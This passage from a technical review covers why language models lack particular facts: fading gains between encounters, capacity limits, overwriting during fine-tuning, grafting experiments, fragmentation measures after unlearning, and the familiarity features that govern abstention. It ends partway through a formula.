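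If the line continues, the whole gain disappears after roughly 100 billion tokens, with estimates from about 70 billion to a trillion depending on the test. The team infers a "learnability threshold", an interval between encounters beyond which the gains from seeing a fact never accumulate. If the threshold is 100 billion tokens, a fact could appear almost 100 times, evenly spaced, in a ten-trillion-token corpus and the model would still not retain it. But the team followed the fading for only 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, so the estimate depends on extending the line more than tenfold. The threshold probably also differs between facts, since related facts in the corpus may support or contradict a given fact.

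Training choices affect how fast these gains fade. Cutting the number of text sequences per step from 2,048 to 128 made each encounter with a fact add more, but the gain faded faster and the estimated threshold fell by a factor of dozens. Repeating a passage word for word also produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but they faded faster. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per encounter than the 1-billion-parameter one, but OLMo gained no more from a new fact after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion. Longer training seems to add knowledge by presenting more facts often enough for the model to retain them, without making it learn faster.

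### Facts that arrive before the recall circuit

Very early in training, a network may learn almost nothing about individual facts, even ones that recur. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues studied this in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) by training an 8-layer transformer on biographies of tens of thousands of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The test biographies used sentence patterns that the network had never seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting text.

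The network first learned which values were common, such as which cities people tend to come from. Its loss then plateaued at the level an ideal model would reach using only these frequencies, with no information about any individual. The network started to learn who came from where only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

To recall a person's birthplace, the network has to look up the person in its feed-forward blocks at the end of the name, and attention has to carry the result to the position where the network predicts the city. During training, corrections for errors travel backwards along the same connections. Before attention links the city to the name, the correction for a wrong city spreads over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the feed-forward blocks that need to store the fact.

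To test this, the team saved one network's attention patterns at various points in training and imposed them on a second network as it trained from scratch. The second network had no plateau when it was given patterns saved after the first network's plateau. Patterns from the first thousand steps worked worse than those of an untrained network, probably because attention at that stage goes to the words that name the attribute and little goes to the person's name.

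A model will therefore retain little of a fact if every mention of it falls within the plateau. This probably explains few of the gaps in large models. Their pretraining runs for trillions of tokens, and the larger OLMo was already learning new facts at its full rate by 170 billion, although the smaller one was still erratic at that point. Real text, unlike the uniform biographies, also mentions some people far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues found that a moderate imbalance of this kind shortened the plateau, because the network could build its recall circuit on the frequent names and then use it for the rest. The drawback is that the rare names get fewer mentions.

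### Overwriting

Later training can damage what a model has already learned. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their network on people it had never met, its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny feed-forward network without attention behaved the same way, which suggests that new entries in the feed-forward memory disturb the old ones. Mixing the original biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced the damage and helped the network recover, but did not prevent the initial drop.

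The collapse seems to come from training on unfamiliar people, not from further training as such. In another test, some people appeared so rarely in pretraining that the network got only about half their attributes right. Fine-tuning on these people caused no collapse, and accuracy on them rose to nearly 70%.

Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive or Forgetful?*, had earlier taught 23 kinds of fact to BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, one kind at a time in repeated cycles. Networks that started from random weights forgot most of each kind as soon as they moved on to the next, and repetition barely helped. Pretrained networks also forgot at first, but retained all 23 kinds after several cycles. Networks forgot old facts most when the new ones closely resembled them.

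In the early cycles, a pretrained model's performance on one kind of fact could collapse and then recover after the model learned an unrelated kind, without seeing the original facts again. Zucchet and colleagues also saw partial recoveries of this sort. Training on unrelated facts can't teach a model someone's birthplace, so the weights must still have held the information in some form. A sudden drop in accuracy after fine-tuning can therefore be shallow ignorance, even though nobody trained the model to withhold anything.

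### Competition for capacity

A network's weights hold far fewer bits than its training text, so it cannot keep everything. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as lossy compression, like MP3 encoding, which drops the frequencies people can't hear. The network keeps whatever helps it predict text.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter if training presents each fact about 1,000 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data, which contains no patterns to exploit, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Even at 2 bits, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which by the first paper's estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and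 textbooks. Limited capacity alone therefore does not explain why models of that size lack so many encyclopaedic facts.

Whether a model learns a set of facts depends partly on their share of the training text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text in different proportions. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model given 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero at a 30% share and about 80% at a 40% share.

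Longer training hardly helped. With the share of biographies fixed at 20%, the team extended training until the smaller model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, but both still scored near zero. How often a fact appears in training is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned it, unless one also knows the model's size and what else it was learning.

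Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of dividing limited capacity. In simplified form, suppose a fact takes b bits of capacity to store, and storing it saves b bits of prediction loss each time it comes up. If it comes up once every N tokens, each bit of capacity used for it saves 1/N bits of loss per token. The same capacity could instead capture some regularity of ordinary web text, which would save more in a small model than in a large one that has already captured the most useful regularities. Storing the fact minimises the loss only when 1/N exceeds the saving per bit from the alternative. This explains why knowledge appears abruptly as either the model or the fact's share of the text grows. It also explains the team's finding that a model memorises more people in total when some of the biographies are discarded, since the remaining ones then come up more often.

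These models are tiny, and biographies made up a far larger share of their training text than encyclopaedias do in practice (Wikipedia is less than 0.1% of the data for OLMo 2). But the team found a similar threshold in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the relation it predicted between model size and threshold also held for facts from Wikipedia.

Newer models do not seem to know more rare facts than older models of the same size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Among 100 models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size did not improve significantly over time, although small models have become much better at reasoning. Li's explanation is that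 a network can compress a skill into a general procedure, whereas an arbitrary fact such as a founding year needs its own bits. The test's design somewhat favours the link with size, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed.

### A map of 791,060 facts

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) mapped what five open models know about Arab culture. They drew 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked the models about each one in both Arabic and English. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, the 12- and 31-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 35B and gpt-oss-120B. Each model answered every question eight times. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise.

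The share of facts a model didn't know ranged from 67% (gpt-oss in English) to 93% (Llama in Arabic). Even among the tenth of facts about the most-viewed subjects, every model was missing at least 58%. The automatic grader misgraded 4.6–13.4% of facts in the four sets of results the team checked, mostly by rejecting right answers, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower.

The title refers to how much the models agree, which the team measured with the Jaccard overlap, the number of facts in both of two sets divided by the number in at least one. For pairs of models from different families, the overlap was 0.75–0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16–0.61 for known ones. But the sets of unknown facts are very large, and very large sets overlap a lot by chance. The overlap of unknown facts was only 1.1–1.6 times what chance would produce, while the overlap of known facts was 5–12 times.

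An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose two models each lack 80% of the facts and know the other 20%, and compare independent models with a pair that agree more often:

| | Independent models | Models that agree more |
|---|---|---|
| Facts unknown to both | 64% | 74% |
| Facts known to both | 4% | 14% |
| Overlap of unknown facts | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Overlap of known facts | 0.11 | 0.54 |

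The extra agreement adds ten percentage points to both of the first two rows because, with only two categories, any rise in shared ignorance brings an equal rise in shared knowledge. This increase is small relative to the huge set of unknown facts but large relative to the small set of known ones. Models share far more of their knowledge than chance would produce, so "knowledge is private" is a misleading summary. The absolute overlap is still useful in practice. A fact that one model did not know was unknown to a model from another family 76–99% of the time, which was 4 to 22 percentage points above the second model's overall rate of unknown facts.

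Similar training data would explain much of this agreement. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora that different groups had collected, and found that largely the same facts were common or rare in all of them (rank correlations of 0.87–0.97). But Aijaz and colleagues did not examine the models' training data, and a badly worded question or an incomplete list of accepted answers would also make every model fail on the same question.

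Increasing model size helped only a little. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma knew 12.9% of the facts in Arabic and 17.0% in English, compared with 6.5% and 10.0% for the 12-billion-parameter model. The larger model still did not know at least 80% of the facts in each language, and the smaller model also lacked 98% of those.

Reasoning recovered even less. Letting the 12-billion-parameter Gemma reason before answering raised the known share from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. The team also varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss on a sample of 150,001 facts. The highest setting used about 20 times as many reasoning tokens as the lowest and raised the known share in Arabic from 11.5% to 16.1%. In English, going from medium to high effort slightly lowered the known share. These figures exclude the roughly 16% of questions on which the model, at high effort, mostly ran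 out of tokens before answering. Both models used about twice as many tokens on unknown Arabic facts as on known ones, and at least 98.8% of the reasoning on unknown facts led to a wrong answer.

The team also simulated a system that avoids this waste by taking one trial answer and continuing only if it is right. For Gemma, this cut the rate of wrong answers in Arabic from 90.3% to 1.6%. A deployed system could not do this because it would have no answer key to check the trial answer against.

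### Missing or out of reach

Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the models lack the unknown facts rather than failing to retrieve them. Their first argument is that for 91–98% of unknown facts, none of the eight samples gave the right answer. The definition of "unknown" guarantees much of this result. With eight valid samples, a fact with two right answers already counts as weak, so an unknown fact can have at most one.

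Eight samples are also too few to rule out an answer that the model rarely gives. If the model produces the right answer 1% of the time, all eight samples will miss it 92% of the time, and at 5% they will miss it 66% of the time. In the experiments on hidden knowledge, even 1,000 samples did not include some answers that a probe ranked first.

Their second argument comes from a probe that reads the model's hidden state just before the model answers. Given one known fact and one unknown fact, the probe would rank them correctly 89–95% of the time across the three models tested. But the team trained the probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and a model can also answer wrongly because it has stored a fact but can't retrieve it. The probe does not test for the answer itself and would label that fact unknown too, so its success does not show that the weights contain nothing.

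The reasoning results are better evidence for the authors' view. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered about half of the facts a model seemed to have stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of the rest. On the Arabic facts, the highest effort setting turned only about 5% of the facts gpt-oss did not fully know into known ones. Most of the unknown facts therefore resemble missing facts more than stored facts that are hard to recall. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, questions and definitions of success.

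The authors also allow that the cause might be "irrecoverable extraction", where the fact is stored but the model can't retrieve it, and argue that the gap is real for practical purposes either way. That is reasonable for someone who only wants an answer, but not enough if the ignorance has to last, because further training could make a stored fact accessible again.

Most of these facts probably appeared in the training text. Developers of open models routinely include Wikipedia in their pretraining data, so the five models were probably trained on many of the articles. A typical fact probably appeared a few times, became slightly more probable each time, and then faded. The weights might still hold a trace that is too weak to produce an answer but strong enough to speed up relearning. Researchers could test this by checking whether these models learn the facts faster than a similar model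 trained without Arabic Wikipedia.

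## What is missing inside a model that never learned a fact

A model that never learned a fact usually still answers questions about it, and nothing obvious in its hidden states shows that anything is missing. Researchers can find out what it lacks by comparing it with a nearly identical model that did learn the fact. They can also copy part of the second model's computation into the first and check whether the first then gives the correct answer.

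### One hidden state from a model that knows

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) built such a pair of models from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the whole set and another, the retain-only model, on everything except the questions about ten of the authors.

The retain-only model gives fluent wrong answers about those ten. Asked for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on 30 June 1975, it gives Anaya Jehangir, when the right answer is Hina Ameen. For an author born in Tokyo, it gives Hiroshi Saito instead of Takashi Nakamura. Both answers are full names that suit the place of birth, so the model lacks something quite specific.

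To measure the gap, the team gave the retain-only model each question and the part of the correct answer before each token, then checked whether it predicted that token. It got 61% of the tokens right. Many of the tokens in "The author's full name is Hina Ameen" follow from the question and ordinary grammar, so a model can predict them without having learned who the author is. Some of the 39% it missed also reflect wording rather than facts. One TOFU answer begins "The illustrious author", and a model that had learned the author's name could still fail to predict "illustrious".

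The team then ran both models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the retain-only model's hidden state at the final token with the one from the model that had learned about the author, then let the retain-only model finish the computation with its own weights. Replacing this one vector raised its accuracy from 61% to 100%.

This resembles activation patching, but in Meng and colleagues' experiments, the model that received the hidden state had already learned that the Space Needle is in Seattle, so its later layers could have supplied part of the answer. The retain-only model's weights contain nothing that links the Karachi author to the name Hina Ameen, so that information must come from the grafted vector.

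Kim and colleagues conclude that a model produces an answer in two stages. The earlier layers put the answer into the hidden state (formation), and the later layers turn it into output (readout). In a model that never learned the fact, formation is missing but readout works.

This is a reasonable reading, but "formation" here includes fetching information from earlier words. The team grafted the final token's hidden state, which already contains whatever attention has fetched, so the experiment can't show whether the retain-only model's attention heads would have fetched the answer if it had been available. Readout may require very little further processing, because each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state. A vector that already favours "Hina" will therefore reach the end unless a later layer counteracts it.

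### The layer where formation ends

A graft at the last layer succeeds almost automatically because it transfers a finished prediction. After layer 32 of Llama 3.1 8B, only a final rescaling and the output matrix remain, and these probably differ little between two copies of the same model after brief fine-tuning. The earliest layer at which grafts begin to work is therefore better evidence of where in the network the answer forms than the 100% figure alone.

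Kim and colleagues define the boundary between formation and readout, for a text x whose correct next token is t, as

b(x) = min { ℓ : top token of R(k+1…L)[h(k, x)] is t, for every k ≥ ℓ }

Here h(k, x) is the hidden state at layer k of the model that learned the fact, L is the number of layers, and R(k+1…L) is the retain-only model's remaining layers, including its output matrix. The boundary is the earliest layer at which the graft works and also works at every later layer. If grafts fail at layers 1 to 17, succeed at 18, fail at 19 and succeed from 20 to 32, the boundary is 20. The team treats the isolated success at layer 18 as noise.

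The boundary varied widely from token to token, so the layer where knowledge of the ten authors is complete also varies. For many tokens, the boundary may come late. When the team tried to make a model forget the authors by changing its layers up to one fixed depth, forgetting worked best with a depth near the second-to-last layer because, they explain, going deeper covers the boundaries of more tokens. If many answers finish forming only a few layers before the end, the experiment shows only that the ignorant model can handle those last few layers.

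Choosing a separate depth for each token worked better than any fixed depth. Developers rarely have a retain-only model to find the boundary with, so the team used the logit lens to estimate it as the earliest layer from which the right token stays ranked first. In their comparison, this estimate matched the true boundary better than estimates from two newer lenses that need training.

The retain-only model was also an easy case. It had learned the style of TOFU from 190 other authors, and names like "Hina" consist of tokens that were common in Llama's pretraining data. A model that lacked a whole subject might have had little training in producing the subject's special terms. Its readout could then be faulty too, and a graft from a model that knew the subject might work only very late in the network.

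### New facts can enter in two places

Grafting weights instead of hidden states gives a more detailed picture. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma 1.1, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL on facts about 1,000 invented films, such as which actors starred together. They then ran each original model, which had never learned these facts, and switched to the fine-tuned weights only while it processed certain tokens. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five predictions.

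Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the final token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else left accuracy near zero. Sometimes one of the two places was enough, depending on the model and the wording of the sentence.

When using the fine-tuned weights only at the name is enough to produce the co-star, the original weights at the final token can fetch and output a fact they never learned. This supports the idea of an intact readout and covers the fetching step that the TULIP experiment leaves untested. But sometimes using the fine-tuned weights only at the final token is enough. They then produce the co-star from a name that carries no new information, so part of the fact must be stored in the weights used at the final token.

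In Llama and Gemma, Nief and colleagues traced this late recall mainly to the feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the network and to the attention output matrix. The rest of the attention mechanism did not need to have learned the fact. It worked almost as well with weights from a model trained on sentences of the same form that did not teach the fact in the direction being tested.

A model that never learned a fact can lack up to two things: the information its early layers would add at the subject's name, and a late response to that name at the final token (late recall). Saying that such a model's readout is intact is too simple for Llama and Gemma. It fits GPT-2 XL and Pythia better, because their late recall was much weaker. Late recall would also help explain why some of the boundaries in TULIP come so near the end of the network.

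Like the TOFU facts, these all came from brief fine-tuning, mostly on templated sentences. The team also fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model. Again, the name and the final token together recovered nearly all of the performance, but each recovered less on its own than it had for the invented films.

### Activation fragmentation

Grafting requires a model that knows the fact. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a sign of ignorance that researchers could measure in one model on its own. They took a question with its answer, such as one about Harry Potter, and made an anonymised copy in which Harry Potter became "Alex Ryden" and Hogwarts became "Crystal Academy". They ran the model on both texts, averaged the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens, and subtracted:

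d(i) = h(qᵢ) − (1/K) Σ h(aᵢₖ)

Here qᵢ is the original text and the aᵢₖ are its K anonymised copies (only one in the main test). The original and its copies share most of their grammar and wording, so the subtraction should cancel those out and leave what the model associates with the names.

The hypothesis is that if a model knows a subject, the differences for many questions about it will point in roughly the same direction. If it doesn't, they will scatter, which the team calls activation fragmentation. To measure this, they split the questions into ten batches and averaged the differences within each batch. One of their main scores is

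F = 1 − average of cos²θ

where θ is the angle between two batch averages, and the average runs over all pairs of batches. F is 0 if all the batch averages lie along one line and 1 if they are all perpendicular.

As a two-dimensional example with one question per batch, suppose two questions about an author give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). The cosine of the angle between them is (16 − 1)/17, or 0.88. Its square is 0.78, so F is 1 − 0.78, or 0.22. If the differences were (4, 1) and (−1, 4), the cosine would be 0 and F would be 1.

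The team tested ten chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 96 questions about Harry Potter, the known subject, and 100 questions from TOFU, the unknown one. None of the models had trained on TOFU, and none answered any of its questions correctly. At the layer that separated the two sets best, F was higher for TOFU in all ten models, by an average of 0.69.

### One fictional world against eighty authors

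The two sets differ in more than whether the models know them, so the result may be weaker than it looks. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world and repeat the same few names, and the anonymised copies always change Harry Potter to Alex Ryden. The TOFU questions are a random sample of 100 from 4,000, which would cover almost 80 of the 200 authors. Each author has a different name and a different replacement, so the differences would probably scatter even in a model that knew every author well.

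The two-dimensional example shows how large this effect can be. If we add another author whom the model knows equally well, with the differences (1, 4) and (−1, 4), each author's own pair still gives an F of 0.22. But across all six pairs that the four differences form, F is 0.67, about three times as high, even though the model isn't ignorant of either author.

Peleg and colleagues also compared TOFU with Star Wars and with another set of Harry Potter questions, and again found more scatter for TOFU. This doesn't solve the problem, because each added set also concerns a single fictional world. A fairer test would use questions about 80 real authors as the known set, or questions about one invented world as the unknown set. The wording could also be matched, as in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), which generates unfamiliar statements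 with the same distribution of word pairs as statements about familiar fiction.

The choice of layer also inflated the result. At the best layer, the gap in F between the two sets was 21.5 times the typical spread between models. It fell to 1.65 times the spread at a fixed layer 80% of the way through each of nine models, and to 0.31 times at the halfway layer. At layer 18, where the team reports results for all ten models, the two Qwen2.5 models scattered more on Harry Potter than on TOFU.

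The models answered only 4–32% of the Harry Potter questions correctly, so the "known" set was also not very well known. At layer 18, Gemma 2B had the widest gap in F, although it answered the fewest questions. Qwen2.5 14B answered the most, and its gap was in the wrong direction. F therefore does not seem to measure the ability to answer. It may measure familiarity with the names, or how often the same names recur. The texts also included the answers, so the models did not have to recall anything.

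The team used TOFU because, they argue, training a model from scratch without a chosen subject costs too much, so there is "no true oracle". Such models now exist. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares language models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) does the same for models of protein sequences. Researchers could calculate F for the same biology questions in a filtered and an unfiltered language model. The names and the variety of topics would be identical, so a higher F in the filtered model would be much better evidence of ignorance. A cheaper experiment would calculate F for the same 100 TOFU questions before and after fine-tuning a model on them.

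### Fragmentation after unlearning

Peleg and colleagues hoped that fragmentation would reveal whether unlearning had removed knowledge or only suppressed it. They applied five unlearning methods to three models, with Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare as the subjects to forget. The methods included gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting the text to be forgotten, and RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes the model's hidden states on that text toward a random vector.

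They report that gradient ascent mostly changes the output and leaves the internal geometry intact, whereas RMU disturbs it more. Their figures for F do not show a consistent pattern of this kind:

| Model and subject | F before unlearning | After gradient ascent | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Harry Potter | 0.493 | 0.439 | 0.493 |
| Llama 3 8B, Star Wars | 0.455 | 0.591 | 0.460 |
| Llama 3 8B, Shakespeare | 0.370 | 0.436 | 0.370 |
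| Qwen2.5 7B, Star Wars | 0.473 | 0.370 | 0.354 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Shakespeare | 0.352 | 0.255 | 0.439 |

In all five cases, gradient ascent reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones to zero, but F rose in two cases and fell in three. Scatter is therefore not a reliable sign of ignorance, since by that measure Qwen became less ignorant of Star Wars and Shakespeare as it lost the ability to answer. RMU left F almost unchanged in Llama 3, but the model's answers also stayed about as close to the correct ones as before, so the unlearning may have failed.

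The team also tested whether fragmentation predicts how much knowledge outsiders can recover. Across about 45 unlearned models, those with a higher F tended to be less accurate when the prompt included example questions and answers (rank correlation −0.50). But models with more scatter, by a related measure, tended to recover more when the team steered their hidden states (+0.48). The team suggests that prompting needs one coherent direction, while steering may benefit from having more directions, but has not tested this explanation. The examples also never raised an unlearned model's accuracy by more than two questions out of 25, so there was very little recovery through prompting to predict.

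### Truth signals on facts a model cannot produce

If a model knows a fact, its hidden states should differ between true and false statements of it. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) examined whether this signal becomes more spread out when the model doesn't know the fact. It used sentence pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Vicidomini took the hidden state at the full stop, so that the final token was the same in both sentences, and found the single direction along which the pairs differed most.

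The next step was to compare that direction with a probe that could use the whole hidden state. The score is the chance that a random true sentence ranks above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the full probe does much better than the single direction, much of the signal lies in other directions. These are the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B:

| Sentences | Single direction | Full probe | Gap |
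|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, a set of often obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model had learned the common facts but correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact statements. Vicidomini concludes that the truth signal is concentrated in one direction for known facts and more diffuse for unknown ones. However, the gap differs by only 0.011 between known and unknown facts, while mixing two kinds of material widened it by 0.141. As with fragmentation, varied questions can produce most of the scatter that one might attribute to ignorance.

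Results from 14 small models are inconclusive. Vicidomini reports that within each family, the gap narrows as the model knows more. This holds for the two Llama 3.2 models. But in the Granite family, the model that knew 34% of the facts had a slightly wider gap than the one that knew 26% (0.150 compared with 0.144). The chat version of Gemma 2 knew slightly less than the base version, yet its gap was much narrower (0.007 compared with 0.098).

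There is better evidence that the truth signal is weaker on less familiar facts, since even the full probe's score fell from 0.989 to 0.854. Ignorance may not be the only cause of the weaker signal. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that these signals depend on how closely a statement resembles the training text. A model might therefore know a fact and still show a weak signal because the sentence is worded unusually.

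A score of 0.854 is also surprisingly high for facts that the model mostly failed to produce. It may partly reflect knowledge that the model has but doesn't output, and partly how plausible the facts are. For example, CounterFact includes questions about the mother tongue of minor historical figures, and French is a good guess for someone with a French-looking surname, even if the model knows nothing about them.

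### Whether the gap itself is represented

The retain-only model probably has no internal marker for the missing name "Hina Ameen". Its training never included that author, so nothing would have taught it that the name was missing. The hidden state where the answer should form leads instead to another plausible name from Karachi, and a researcher without the other model for comparison would see what looks like an ordinary answer forming.

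A model can, however, represent that a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues found features that respond to unfamiliar names, and Brzezinka (2026) tested for a broader signal of the same kind in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*. Brzezinka asked four versions of the Polish model Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, "Who is X? Answer in one sentence" about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. This is a fairer comparison than Harry Potter against TOFU because only the name changes between questions.

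Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity in a feed-forward block was at the end of the question. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i,

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ² and C = Σ pᵢ²

so 1/C is roughly the number of neurons that are doing the work. With four equally active neurons, each pᵢ is 0.25, C is 0.25 and 1/C is 4. If one neuron accounts for nearly all the activity, 1/C is close to 1.

The better of C and a related entropy measure separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with a score of 0.97–1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Picking the best layer and measure could produce scores of up to about 0.7 by luck, well below these. The measures also partly separated obscure athletes from invented ones (0.70–0.82), though both should have been equally unfamiliar, so some of the signal may come from the form of the name. Brzezinka counted separation in either direction, so the scores do not show that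 familiar names always produce more concentrated activity.

Recognising a name is also different from knowing facts about the person. The smallest Bielik model separated famous athletes from invented ones with a score of 0.95, but under strict grading it did not describe any of the 42 famous ones correctly every time. The largest model did so for 19. A typical error was to identify the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly but credit him with a world championship he never won.

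Among the famous athletes, no measure reliably separated those a model described correctly from those it made things up about. A probe on the largest model reached 0.93, but the group with errors had only nine athletes, and Brzezinka treats the result as only suggestive. A missing fact about a familiar person may therefore leave hardly any trace of its own. An unfamiliar name leaves a clear trace, but this rarely affected what the Bielik models wrote. Across 2,520 answers, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, the models declined only twice and hedged only once.

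## How a model registers that it does not know

A model can lack a fact without detecting the gap. If asked which sport an obscure person plays, it will still rank some sport as most likely. To abstain, it needs an internal signal that it has no answer, and training that connects this signal to words such as "I don't have information about this person". If the signal or the connection is missing, the model makes something up, which researchers call a hallucination. A researcher could read a signal of unfamiliarity from the Bielik models' hidden states, but the models almost never acted on it.

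### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

The best-known evidence for such a signal comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who found sparse-autoencoder features for familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2. To sort names into known and unknown, they took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete statements about each one, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got every attribute wrong, and they discarded the rest. Some labels will be wrong, because a model can correctly guess attributes of an unfamiliar person, or have learned about a person but not the attributes tested.

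They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's separation score for unknown names is

s = f(unknown) − f(known)

where f is the share of names in each group on which the feature is active. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. Swapping the two terms gives the score for known names. A feature might respond only to obscure films, so the team scored each one separately on players, films, cities and songs, and ranked it by its lowest score. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of ordinary text.

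In the 2-billion-parameter model, the scores rose through the early layers and levelled off from about layer 9. This timing would fit a signal that depends on how much the earlier feed-forward blocks have retrieved about the name. The best unknown-name feature responded to the made-up names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (a Beatles song), while the best known-name feature responded to real names such as Michael Jordan and "12 Angry Men". The features also behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the model's training data ended.

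The team next tested whether the features could control abstention in the chat version of the model. They asked 100 questions about unknown names of each kind, some of which the model already declined to answer. Adding the unknown-name feature to the hidden states made it decline almost all of them. Removing that feature's direction from every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state sharply reduced abstention, and adding the known-name feature reduced it slightly. In one case, the model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer after the team added the known-name feature.

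Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the base model, which had no chat training. They conclude that pretraining produces the recognition signal and that fine-tuning later connects it to declining to answer. Google's report on Gemma 2 does mention training examples that encourage the model to do so. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The signal may also affect recall. Some attention heads copy a name's attributes to the final token, and in Gemma these heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to a known name, while adding the known-name feature increased it. If the model uses the features in this way, a wrong "unfamiliar" signal could stop it from retrieving a fact stored in its weights.

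### Abstention as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which inhibit the default features and allow an answer. The name Michael Batkin does not activate the "known entity" features, so the default features stay active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

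In this account, the model only has to detect familiarity, and it abstains when it finds none. This would explain how a model can decline a question about someone who never appeared in its training text, even though nothing in its weights marks that person as missing.

It would also explain why models make false claims about people they have heard of. A name can be familiar enough to switch off the default even if the weights don't contain the fact the user wants, and the model then produces something plausible. When Anthropic's researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous deep-learning paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan. When the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Bielik's false claim about Robert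 Lewandowski's world championship may have a similar cause, although Bielik hardly ever abstains, so it may have no default to switch off.

If someone removes the facts about a subject from a model but leaves its names familiar, the model will therefore probably give confident wrong answers more often than it declines to answer. This is an inference, since Anthropic studied only gaps that arose by accident.

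This account has weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The researchers also had to push the features well above their ordinary levels to get interesting effects. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not by itself make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

### Steering a feature and using it

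Ferrando and colleagues' steering has the same weakness, because such strong steering might make the model abstain through computations that the feature never triggers in normal use. Che and Li (2026) tested this on the same two Gemma features in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*.

The original findings replicated. On 800 held-out names, the known-name feature scored 0.874 at separating known from unknown names and the unknown-name feature scored 0.745, where 0.5 is chance. Steering with the unknown-name feature raised abstention on 400 new questions from 33% to 79%.

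The result changed when they kept the feature within its natural range. They set it, at the last token of the name, to a value near the top of what it reaches on ordinary questions. Abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. At the level that the published steering reaches, which is higher than on any unedited question, abstention rose by 12 points. (This is less than the 46 points in the replication because here they edited only one token.)

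They then built 148 pairs of questions, each with one known and one unknown name. The model abstained more often on the unknown names, by 27.7 percentage points. To find out how much of this difference a feature carries, they copied its value from the unknown name to the known one and calculated

installation = (rise in abstention on known names) / (natural difference)

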